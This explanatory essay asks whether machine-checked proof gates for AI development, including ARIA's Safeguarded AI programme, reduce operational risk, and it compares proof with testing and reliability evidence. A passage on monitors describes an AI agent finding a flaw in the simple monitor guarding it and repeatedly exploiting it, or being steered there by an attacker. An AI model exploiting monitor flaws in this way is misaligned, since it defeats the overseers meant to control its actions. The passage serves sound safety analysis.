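# Does proof-based governance of AI development reduce operational risk?

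## What is being compared: proof, testing and operational risk

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or an exhaustive search that amounts to one, to show that a program behaves as a precise written description requires. Most software is released without it. Developers test the program on examples, colleagues review the code, and the team fixes what breaks after release. Some researchers now want AI development to rely on proof, so that software or an AI system goes into use only after a computer has checked a proof that it meets its description.

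Mathematical governance is a convenient label, though not an established term, for proposals that make a decision to merge code, release a product or deploy a system depend on a machine-checked proof. A proof gate is the point in the process where work stops if it lacks the required proof. The main current example is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The alternative is ordinary engineering assurance, which means testing, code review, process standards, staged release, monitoring and incident response, without proof. The two overlap in practice, since teams that prove things about their software nearly always test it as well.

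### A permission check

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, issue refunds to customers. Before each refund is paid, a short function approves the agent's request only if the agent has permission and budget left.

A formal specification states the required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Write T for the table of permissions, L for the agent's spending limit, s for what it has spent so far and c for the cost of the request. Then:

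    approve = true   if and only if   (agent, refund) is in T   and   s + c ≤ L

The "if and only if" matters. With a bare "only if", a function that refuses every request would satisfy the specification.

The programmer copies the formula into code and writes three tests. The limit is £1,000 and the agent has spent £600.

- The agent holds the permission and asks for £400. The function should approve.
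- The agent lacks the permission and asks for £400. The function should refuse.
- The agent holds the permission and asks for £401. The function should refuse.

All three pass. But the program stores amounts in pence as 32-bit integers, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647, and in many programming languages a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. A request for £21,474,836.47 on top of the £600 therefore produces a negative total, which is below £1,000, so the function approves the request. This defect is a fault. A failure is wrong behaviour in use, and it occurs only when somebody sends such a request. Honest customers may never send one, but an attacker looking for a weakness might do so within the hour.

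The three amounts can take roughly 10²⁸ combinations of values, so nobody can test them all. A good tester would still try the largest number, and an experienced reviewer might spot this well-known mistake, but proof doesn't depend on someone thinking of it. A verification tool turns the code and the specification into proof obligations, logical statements that someone must prove before the program counts as correct. One obligation here is that the machine's answer to "s + c ≤ L" agrees with true arithmetic for all values in range. The giant request is a counterexample, so the programmer rewrites the comparison as c ≤ L − s. Since s lies between 0 and L, L − s does too and cannot wrap round. The machine's answer is therefore right for every non-negative c, which covers all 10²⁸ combinations.

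If a manager withdraws the agent's refund permission on Monday but the change doesn't reach the table until Tuesday night, the function will approve refunds throughout Tuesday that the company has forbidden. Every approval meets the specification, which mentions the table but not the manager. This difference between what a specification requires and what its users needed is called the specification gap. The company could narrow it by requiring the function to refuse refunds whenever the table is more than five minutes old, and could prove that the code does so. But a proof about the code cannot show that the table's entries match the manager's decisions, because that depends on events outside the code.

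Gaps in a specification can cause deaths. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, describes how a soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates of an air strike into a GPS receiver, changed its battery and pressed "Fire". The receiver was designed to reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change, and three soldiers reportedly died. The committee attributed the error to a failure to consider the larger system when defining the safety properties, and suggested the missing property, that the target must be more than some safe distance away. A proof that the receiver met its original design would not have removed the danger.

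A proof also relies on a trusted base of things that nobody has proved: the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and the code that connects the function to the rest of the system. If the payment system has a second route that never calls the permission check, the theorem remains true but does not protect payments made through that route. Proponents accept these limits. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of expected attacks may omit real ones, and that assumptions in the trusted base may fail in deployment. It also says that its proofs do not address misconfiguration, which is arguably the problem with the stale permission table.

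### From a specification to a full proof

Such proofs belong to a family of techniques called formal methods, many of which do much less than prove a program correct.

| Technique | Applied to the permission check | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification alone | Write the rule down exactly and prove nothing | Nothing about the code, though the writer must decide, for instance, whether a request for exactly the remaining budget passes |
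| Model checking | Describe two agents that share one budget, and let a tool explore every order in which their requests can arrive | No reachable state of the model overspends; the code may still differ from the model |
| Sound static analysis | Run a tool that finds every possible overflow, at the price of some false alarms | If the tool raises no alarm, the code has no overflow; permissions remain unchecked |
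| Full proof | Prove that the code meets the whole specification | Correct behaviour on every input, given the trusted base |

The model-checking row shows a problem that the earlier proof missed. If two requests for £400 arrive together, the function may check both while £400 is left and approve both. The proof assumed that s stayed fixed while the function ran.

*Formal Methods* (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, 2020), a survey of industrial practice, observes that stronger guarantees usually take more work, and its examples cover the range. Amazon's cloud division has used TLA+, a language for specifying and checking designs, since 2011. Facebook runs a tool called Infer over its mobile apps to look for memory errors and other common bugs, and engineers have analysed parts of the Airbus A380's code with Astrée and Frama-C. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, is at the most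 laborious end. ARIA puts that work at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person per year. "The team used formal methods" can therefore describe very different amounts of work, and a finding about overflow checkers is poor evidence about full proof, or the reverse.

### What ordinary assurance contains

For the refund function, ordinary assurance would begin with the three tests and many more, some generated automatically. A second programmer would review the code, and a process standard would specify what the team must document and who signs it off. The company might then release the agent to one customer in a hundred, monitor the refunds for unusual patterns, and keep a procedure for switching the agent off and recovering the money. Monitoring might catch the stale table, which the proof of the function cannot do, so a company that cut its monitoring to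 fund the proof could easily end up worse off.

Nearly twenty years ago, the National Research Council found that developers of critical software differed from commercial developers mainly in doing far more reviews, documentation and testing, with the same underlying methods. It judged those methods inadequate for complex systems. The Council also acknowledged that evidence for the effectiveness of certification schemes is hard to find. It reported high regard for certification in avionics, where software had played a part in only a handful of incidents, but called certification in software security a "dismal failure".

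One of the schemes it examined, the Common Criteria, illustrates why the effect of proof is hard to isolate. This international standard for certifying security products has seven levels of assurance, and formal specification becomes compulsory at level five. But each step up also requires more structured design documents, more extensive testing and tighter control of the development environment. If products at level six failed less often than products at level four, that difference alone would not show whether formal specification had helped.

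For AI models, ordinary assurance also includes evaluations and red-teaming. Evaluations, or evals, put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often it answers unsafely. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple (2024) objects in *Safeguarded AI* that both can reveal a problem but give little assurance when they find none, because users will write prompts that no tester tried and embed the model in larger programs that no tester built. The same problem arose with the 10²⁸ combinations, but AI models have far more possible inputs, and there is no obvious formula to check them against.

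### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, marked out the field for ARIA in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). The document argued that empirical testing would be too unreliable to certify powerful AI and that proof offered a neglected foundation. A year later, the programme's first thesis turned this argument into a workflow with what Dalrymple called a gatekeeper.

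In this workflow, AI systems and human experts first build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid, and define harm within it. Other AI systems then train a controller and search for a proof that, from every starting condition in a stated family, the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a bound. A formally verified proof checker examines the proof, and the controller goes into use only if the proof passes. In one sample specification, the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. Such a proof would give a bound for every condition in the family, provided the model of the world is right, whereas an eval gives an average over sampled questions. Researchers dispute whether anyone could produce such a proof for a general AI system.

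Dalrymple hoped for mathematical governance in the full sense. Scientists worldwide would agree that developers could feasibly restrict frontier AI to use inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and states and companies would then agree to that restriction.

The plan has since changed substantially. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and his successor, Nora Ammann, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives two reasons for the change: frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18m into tools. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the capabilities the money was meant to buy.

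ARIA now wants an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write specifications, programs and proofs while people inspect the specifications and assumptions. The toolkit's closest feature to a proof gate is what Ammann calls "proof-aware writes", which allow the shared database to refuse a new entry unless it comes with a valid proof. The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22m of a £59m budget on eight such projects, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The ARIA call set out eight-week cycles for this work, in which a team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for review.

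The first thesis proposed a rule about which AI systems may be deployed. The second is mainly an attempt to make proof easy enough for such rules to be practical, and its early results will concern conventional software.

### Three things a proof could be about

The permission check is conventional software around a model. A proof about it holds whatever the agent does, because the proof covers only which requests get through. Sandboxes, which confine a program to a restricted area of a computer, and firewalls, which filter network traffic, are other examples of such software.

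A proof could instead concern the trained model that sends the requests. A neural network is a mathematical function, so one can state theorems about its outputs over a range of inputs. The first difficulty is choosing the theorem. "The agent never requests a refund that the customer is not owed" needs a definition of "owed" that covers every complaint a customer might write. Dalrymple notes that a specification relating only a system's inputs to its outputs can capture properties such as resistance to small disturbances, but not any kind of physical safety, which also requires a model of the surrounding world.

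The remaining candidate is the organisation's own decisions about who belongs in the permission table, how much risk is acceptable and whether to release the agent. Software can enforce a rule that no version ships without a valid proof, and engineers can verify that software. But they cannot prove that the directors chose the right level of risk or will keep enforcing the rule under commercial pressure. Ammann treats these as problems for social science and institutional design, along with the more mundane problem of giving outsiders good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system actually in use.

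Success with one of these objects does not imply success with the others. For example, a permission check that works perfectly will still allow an unwise refund if the agent is authorized to make it. Most of the available evidence concerns conventional software, so applying it to trained models or company decisions requires a separate argument.

### Does the failure rate fall, and did the proof cause it?

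Operational risk is the expected loss from failures in use. For software that answers requests, one starts from the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen request from its real use. With invented figures for the refund function:

    1,000,000 requests a year × 0.00001 probability of failure on demand = 10 failures a year
    10 failures a year × £200 average cost = £2,000 expected loss a year

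If three of the ten failures come from faults in the code and seven from stale tables, a perfect proof of the code removes three and leaves a loss of £1,400, assuming all failures cost the same. But costs may differ, and one refund of £21 million would exceed centuries of losses from stale tables, so a count of faults is only a rough guide to risk. The cost per failure can also rise. The National Research Council remarked that automation tends to make failures rarer and more severe, and a company that trusts its proof may well raise the agent's limit from £1,000 to £100,000.

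The share of failures that proof could prevent matters just as much outside the example. ARIA cites an estimate that 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not depend on phishing, social engineering or a compromised supplier. If that estimate is right, more than half of the cost would remain even if all software were perfectly verified.

To assess a proof gate, we need to know whether failures in use become rarer once it is in place, by enough to lower the expected loss, and whether the proof caused the fall. A company willing to pay for proofs probably also hires careful engineers, keeps its functions small and writes its requirements down properly. Each of these is a confounder, a difference between the compared groups that could itself explain why one has fewer failures. Huisman and colleagues cite an estimate that formalisation may take about 30% of a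 project's time before coding begins, and that much thought about requirements might prevent failures even if nobody finished a proof. They also found no satisfactory, sufficiently general studies comparing how well different development processes reach the same goal.

One way to tell the effects apart is to count the refund function's approvals that result from a stale table. The proof cannot affect these, so they can serve as a negative-control outcome, a type of failure counted to detect causes other than the proof. If they halve in the same months as the arithmetic failures, something besides the proof has changed. For example, someone writing the specification may have asked how old the table was.

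## What theory allows a proof to change

Suppose a larger company runs the same refund function and has 40 failures a year. Before it pays for a proof, it can sort them by cause, because a proof acts directly on only some of the causes. With invented figures again, the result might look like this:

| Cause | Example | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the theorem excludes | The sum wraps round and an oversized request passes | 12 |
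| Specification gaps | The rule sets no limit on the age of the permission table | 14 |
| Trusted base | A compiler error changes the comparison | 2 |
| Environment | A failing disk returns the wrong value for the amount already spent | 5 |
| Operation by people | A manager gives the permission to the wrong agent | 7 |

The trusted base accounts for little here, though researchers have found real faults in the trusted bases of verified systems.

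Real incidents are harder to sort. In September 2004 an air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, lost voice contact with its aircraft. According to the National Research Council, a countdown timer had reached zero and shut the system down. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days until a patch arrived, but nobody carried out the order. Either fixing the bug or restarting the system on schedule would have prevented the outage. We put a failure in the first row of the table if it would not have happened had the code met its specification, so Palmdale belongs there, provided the specification required the system to keep running. The Council also mentions several aircraft accidents involving "mode confusion", in which the software worked as designed but not as the pilots expected, and these belong further down the table.

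The share of failures in the first row probably varies widely between fields. The Council cites a study of medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration, which traced 242 of 3,140 recalls between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software, or 7.7%. For pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, software problems accounted for 41% of the devices recalled between 1990 and 2000. These figures are only a rough guide, because they count recalls rather than harm and some of the software faults must have been gaps in the specification. But 192 of the 242 software recalls came from defects that programmers introduced during maintenance. A proof completed once, before the first release, would have missed those defects, whereas requiring a proof for every change could have caught some of them.

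### The most a proof can save

Let R be the expected annual loss that remains after ordinary testing, c the share of it that comes from faults the theorem excludes, and e the fraction of that share that the proof removes. Then:

    losses from covered faults, after the proof = R × c × (1 − e)
    all other losses                            = R × (1 − c)
    total                                       = R × (1 − ce)

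If every failure costs the same, R can be the number of failures a year. In the table, c is 12/40, or 0.3. Suppose e is 0.95 because the company occasionally runs code that differs from the code it proved. The total then falls to 40 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.95) = 28.6 failures a year. The proof removes 11.4 of the 12 failures it could affect and none of the other 28.

Perfecting the proof would prevent only another 0.6 failures a year, while a better specification could prevent far more. If all 14 failures in the second row came from stale tables, and the company added a rule that caught them and proved that the code obeyed it, c would rise to 0.65 and the total would fall to 15.3. This suggests that a company whose proofs already work well should spend any additional money on the specification.

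The company may also cut other checks to free resources for the proof. If those cuts add a loss h, the total becomes R(1 − ce) + h. In the example, the proof's benefit disappears if weaker monitoring increases the other 28 failures by 41%.

R and c describe what remains after testing. If the testers already try very large numbers, the overflow is gone before the proof starts, and c is smaller. We also can't determine c by counting faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A proof could remove hundreds of such faults and barely change the number of failures, although the expected loss might still fall a lot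 if one of those rare failures would have been catastrophic.

The formula limits only the reduction in failures due to the proof itself. If writing the specification also prompts someone to fix the stale table, the number of other failures falls from 28 as well. If the total then drops from 40 to 20, the proof can account for at most 12 of the 20 failures avoided, and at least eight must have another explanation.

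Some advocates of formal methods expect this indirect benefit to be the larger one. Johnson and Butler, two NASA researchers who wanted formal proof for aircraft computers, wrote in *Design for Validation* (1991) that formal methods give a degree of confidence that less rigorous methods cannot. They added that, "more importantly", formal methods force designers to examine a system in intricate detail and keep it simple enough to analyse. If they are right, a company that demanded simple, carefully examined designs might get much of the benefit without a proof gate, though that demand might be harder to enforce.

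### What a clean test run shows

Testing can also put a limit on the failure rate, and the limit depends on how many tests the program passes. Suppose the refund function fails on a fraction p of its real requests, and testers draw n requests at random from the same mix. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failure can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies:

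    (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
    n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
    p ≈ 3/n,   because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

So it takes 30,000 failure-free requests to show that the function fails less than once in 10,000. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) agrees, giving 4,600 failure-free demands for a bound of 1 in 1,000 and 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. With live traffic of a million requests a year, the company could establish 1 in 10,000 in about 11 days and 1 in 100,000 in under four months, but 1 in a billion would take 3,000 years.

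The bound depends on the test requests having the same mix as real ones, the testers recognising wrong answers, and the program staying the same. Littlewood and Strigini report that the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one, whose reliability has to be demonstrated from scratch.

Attackers break the first of these conditions because they don't choose their requests at random. The function could handle millions of legitimate requests correctly and still fail on the first oversized one. A proof covers rare requests as fully as common ones, which in theory is its clearest advantage over statistical testing.

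### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Civil aviation requires failure rates far below any in the refund example. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure of a critical system is one in a billion per flying hour. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper notes that even this rate implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

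Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate a similar target. A failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight means that a single copy of the system would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Ten thousand copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is still too little data for a good estimate.

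Butler and Finelli considered two ways round the problem. One was a reliability growth model, which predicts a program's future failure rate from its record as programmers find and fix bugs. They fitted one to an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was about 70 times.

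The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent versions would have produced. A long test without joint failures can't show that the versions are independent either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test for a century, see no joint failure, assume the versions were independent, and conclude that the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it was.

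Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by reviewing each kind of evidence available before a system goes into use, including good engineering practice. They found that combining the evidence supports stronger claims, but not claims as strong as the most demanding uses require. A system may still be much more reliable than engineers can show before release. Their 2000 paper cites some control and monitoring systems with a measured rate of about four potentially safety-related failures per hundred million hours, which operators could establish only after very long use. If ordinary assurance sometimes produces software this reliable, a proof can prevent few further failures in those cases.

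Butler and Finelli also argued that experiments can compare formal verification with fault-tolerant design only for systems of low or moderate reliability, meaning those with more than about one failure per ten million hours. For more reliable systems, the choice must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. So we can't expect a trial to show that a proof gate reduces failures where they would be worst. We can hope to measure the effect on ordinary software and then argue about how far it extends.

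How much reliability testing can demonstrate depends on the system. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that a program which receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test, could meet the aviation target after about 16 months of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that other writers had credited them with fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that they had never proposed. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was often whether the simulation was accurate and each answer was judged correctly. For the refund function, three billion tests at a microsecond each take less than an hour, but somebody still has to know what real requests look like. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can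 quantify reliability in some cases but probably not all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### The probability that a program is perfect

The 3/n rule uses only the number of requests sampled, so a proof doesn't change its result. In 2000, Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a proof that some class of fault is absent should strengthen a claim about reliability, and found only informal answers. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, analysts checked the safety software with an automated analysis tool called Malpas, probably the tool's largest use ever. Some of the code was too complex for the tool, and experts ultimately had to judge how much weight to give the results.

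Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, proposed a way to turn such evidence into a number. They call a program perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure. A correct program may not be perfect, because it can meet a bad specification and still fail. To be perfect, it must have the safety properties that the larger system needs. Any given program is either perfect or not, so they define the probability of imperfection over all the programs that the same process might have produced for the same task. It is the share of those programs that contain at least one critical fault.

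The chance that a program is imperfect is different from its failure rate. If the refund function has a 1% chance of being imperfect, it has a 99% chance of never failing, whether it handles a thousand requests or a trillion. A function that fails once in 100,000 requests, by contrast, will fail about ten times in a million. So a successful proof gate should mostly increase the number of programs that never fail in the ways the proofs cover, and measuring its effect would require following many programs.

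The two kinds of number can also be combined. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a program's probability of failure is at most its probability of imperfection times its probability of failure if imperfect. Suppose testing supports a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the refund function if it has a fault, and the proof supports a 1% chance that it has one. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000. Reaching that figure by testing alone would take roughly 100 times as many requests without a failure.

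#### Two channels and a product

Littlewood and Rushby's main result concerns systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. At Sizewell B, for example, either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system is a program of about 100,000 lines that was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is simple and hard-wired.

With two ordinary channels, engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities, because a demand that defeats one may well defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by giving the simple channel, B, a probability of imperfection. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would always save it. They assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. And because B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, it gives no information about whether A will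 fail on this particular demand. Writing pA for the probability that A fails on a random demand and pB for the probability that B is imperfect:

    P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

Engineers don't know pA and pB exactly, though, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that everyone has misunderstood the requirements, which would also make B less likely to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability of a problem common to both channels, such as a wrong safety requirement or a shared sensor:

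    P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They consider 1 in 100,000 a plausible and cautious value for C. With pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. If the engineers improved both channels to 1 in 10,000, the product would shrink to 1 in 100 million, but the bound would only halve, because C would still be 1 in 100,000. Once the product is much smaller than C, further proof about B barely lowers the bound. The calculation depends on C accounting for all the links between the engineers' beliefs. A later paper in the same line of research, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, still treats those links as an unsolved problem for the simple product.

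#### Monitors

The same reasoning applies, with some changes, to a complex system watched by a simple monitor. The refund agent and its permission check have roughly this structure, as does the gatekeeper in ARIA's first thesis. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most the main system's failure rate times the monitor's probability of imperfection, plus a term for whatever the two share. Littlewood and Rushby judge that the monitor would reduce the risk considerably even if its probability of imperfection were as high as, say, 1 in 1,000.

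Applying this encouraging result requires care when the main system is an AI agent, because the product assumes that a flaw in the monitor doesn't make the main system fail more often. That is reasonable for fuel control software, which does the same thing whether or not its monitor has a bug. But an agent that tries many ways to reach its goal may find the flaw by chance and keep using it, or an attacker may steer the agent to it. The agent then misbehaves more often when the monitor can't stop it, so a failure rate measured with a sound monitor is too low for the formula.

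Monitors can also cause failures by intervening when nothing is wrong. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor flagged the aircraft's data as faulty. Its rule treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The resulting reset temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays during the recovery attempt. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor applied its rule exactly and had not malfunctioned.

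#### Where the number could come from

All of this requires a value for the probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors start with a prior belief and revise it based on testing, review and proof, considering what the proof covers and how much they trust the tools. If the channel fails even once in the final tests, the claim no longer holds and the engineers must replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 as credible. But they admit that there was "no experience" of assessing such probabilities because the idea was new, so the range is an informed guess.

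A record of similar systems would give firmer support, and *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops a method for using one. The 3/n rule shows roughly how many systems the record could need. If we treat verified programs as independent draws from one process, an assessor with no other evidence would need 300 of them, none ever found to have a critical fault, to support a probability of imperfection below 1 in 100, and 30,000 to support one below 1 in 10,000. Even then, a clean record might only mean that nobody had yet sent a request that exposes a fault.

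In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting the relevant data, including how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The mathematics for converting proofs into reliability figures existed, but it lacked its most important input.

### Can a proof about a program establish how a machine behaves?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, questions whether a proof about a program should count for much. It argues that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which brings mistakes to light. Proofs about programs would never earn this kind of trust because they are so long and dull that nobody would read them. The paper adds that the specification of a real system would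 also be long and complicated, and that no proof could show that it captured what people wanted.

Machine checking addresses much of the complaint about reading proofs. A proof checker examines every step, however tedious. The social process then applies to the checker, which many people can study and use on thousands of proofs. Johnson and Butler accept that a faulty checker could pass a designer's mistaken proof. But the checker would need a fault that hides the designer's mistake, and that combination should be much rarer than either a mistake or a fault alone.

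Checking a proof by machine does not resolve the complaint about specifications. People can read and argue about the one-line rule for refunds, but a specification thousands of lines long may get no more scrutiny than the proofs De Millo and his colleagues had in mind.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish conclusions about an abstract machine that follows stated axioms. A real computer is a physical object, and only observation can show whether it follows them. So no proof can guarantee what will happen when somebody runs the program.

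Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that Fetzer had misrepresented the practice and goals of their field. The logician Jon Barwise answered more calmly in 1989 that all applied mathematics has the same gap between a model and the thing it describes. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold depends on measurements of the steel, but we don't usually consider it worthless for that reason.

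Johnson and Butler apply this division of labour to computers. They would carry the proof down to basic components such as logic gates and clock crystals, then check by experiment that the real components match their mathematical descriptions. The proof can make other experiments unnecessary. For example, to show by testing that a flight computer with five processors can survive the failure of any one of them, engineers would have to inject more than a million faults, which at one a minute would take almost 1.9 years without a break. A proof that no single fault can bring the system down would replace those tests.

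But Johnson and Butler go further and write that once engineers have proved a design correct, all later analyses should assume it is correct, without estimating the probability of failure from design faults. This is hard to reconcile with their own list of ways a proved design can still be wrong, which includes incorrect axioms, incomplete requirements and errors in the proof. Fetzer's objection is strong against this position but much weaker against Littlewood and Rushby, who treat a proof as strong but fallible evidence and allow for his doubts in the probability of imperfection.

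## Controlled experiments: the same task done with and without formal methods

Theory gives the most a proof can save, but observation is needed to find how much of that a real team saves. The most direct test would give many teams the same task, randomly choose which of them must prove their programs correct, and count the failures that follow. Since the 1980s, researchers have run several experiments roughly like this. In three of the five described here, teams wrote the same program by different methods, and in the other two, teams searched the same program for faults. Researchers did not assign teams at random in any of the five, and only one experiment involved anything close to a proof that a design met its specification.

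### Two firms build the same badge reader

*Producing More Reliable Software* (Widmaier, Smidts and Huang, 2000) describes how a customer for high-assurance software paid two companies to write the same program, which controlled a gate into a restricted building. A visitor swipes a card and types a four-digit code, the program looks both up in a database, and a guard can override its decision. This is much the same job as the permission check on refunds, so of the five experiments, this one is closest to software that might guard an AI agent.

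One company held Level 4 on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how well an organisation controls its process. It used the "waterfall" method, finishing each stage of development before starting the next. The other company used Specware, a tool that generates code from a formal specification and can prove theorems about that specification. Both had the same budget, schedule and requirements, and both could question the customer as often as they liked. The customer had planted two faults in the requirements to see whether either company would notice them. The target was for 99 of every 100 transactions to pass without a serious failure, such as the system freezing or letting an intruder through.

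A group at the University of Maryland then tested both programs. It listed 88 operations that users might perform, with an expected frequency for each, and picked 35 that covered 99.9% of expected use. It ran 200 tests on each of the 35, or 7,000 in all, and combined the results with the frequencies to estimate reliability. The process company's program scored 0.56 and the formal-methods company's scored 0.77, both far below the target. These scores correspond to 44 and 23 serious failures per hundred transactions, respectively.

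The formal-methods team had about half as many failures, but it hadn't proved any theorems. A bug in Specware's code generator put the team behind schedule, so it dropped the proofs. In the formula from the previous section, R(1 − ce), e was zero, so the whole difference between the two programs must have come from something other than proof.

Widmaier and colleagues attribute it to the analysis of the requirements. The formal-methods team spent 178 hours on the analysis, drew detailed state diagrams, built an executable prototype, and found both planted faults. The process company spent 83 hours, judged the document "one of the best seen", and found neither. But the formal-methods team never put the corrections into the program it delivered. Widmaier and colleagues estimate that without those two faults its reliability could have reached 0.98. If so, 21 of every 23 failures came from faults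 the team already knew about, and a proof that the program met the uncorrected requirements would have left those faults in place. However, nobody built or tested the corrected program, and a reliability of 0.98 would still have missed the target.

The companies' records of their hours suggest another explanation.

| Hours spent on | Process company | Formal-methods company |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 83 | 178 |
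| Design | 211 | 52 |
| Implementation | 47 | 283 |
| Integration and testing | 36 | 36 |
| Management | 385 | 8 |
| Total | 762 | 557 |

Excluding management, the formal-methods company put in 549 hours of engineering and the process company 377. The better program therefore took 46% more engineering time, although much of the difference went on problems with the code generator. The formal-methods company also had two computer scientists working on every stage. The process company gave a job that seemed easy to a junior engineer, who got stuck on design tools the company was using for the first time, and senior staff had to rescue the project. Widmaier and colleagues judge that by then the company's process had fallen from Level 4 to somewhere between Levels 1 and 2. The company ran only 16 tests of its own before declaring the software "100% reliable". Its score of 0.56 is therefore poor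 evidence of what a mature process achieves when a company follows it.

The 7,000 tests measure the two programs quite precisely, but they don't make up for having only one program for each method. Another pair of companies might have produced the opposite result.

### Student teams and the choice of method

Universities can supply more teams, though less experienced ones. Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on “Formal Methods Application”*, examine an experiment that Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson published in 2002. Undergraduates, mostly in pairs, wrote a program to simulate elevators. Some had taken a special series of formal-methods courses and had to submit a formal specification with their program. The others had taken the ordinary courses. Six formal-methods teams and 11 ordinary teams handed in programs that compiled. All six formal-methods programs passed a set of six test cases,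 compared with five of the 11 ordinary programs.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the six programs that failed had been scattered at random among the 17 teams, all six would have landed in the ordinary group less than 4% of the time. Berry and Tichy reconstructed the data and also found the difference significant at the 5% level. But six tests reveal little about any one program. Even if the tests were a random sample of real use, a program that passed all six might still fail on almost 40% of requests, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. Sobel and Clarkson did not describe the test cases, so a different six might have given a different ranking.

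Berry and Tichy object mainly that the students chose their own group. The formal-methods students had volunteered for additional courses and sometimes met outside normal class hours, at a pace that some found gruelling. Sobel and Clarkson argued that the groups were equal because their scores on the ACT, an American college entrance test, did not differ significantly. But on a later test of analytical questions from a graduate entrance exam in computer science, the formal-methods students answered 36% more questions correctly than the average student in their year. Their formal-methods courses may have helped, since they took this test afterwards. Berry and Tichy doubt that the courses could account for such a large gap and think it more likely that abler students had signed up.

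We also don't know how the ordinary teams worked. None of them submitted a design diagram, which was optional, and several duplicated code in ways that suggest they had started coding without a plan. Sobel and Clarkson may therefore have compared students who planned with students who didn't. If so, requiring the ordinary teams to write a design in plain English might have closed much of the gap.

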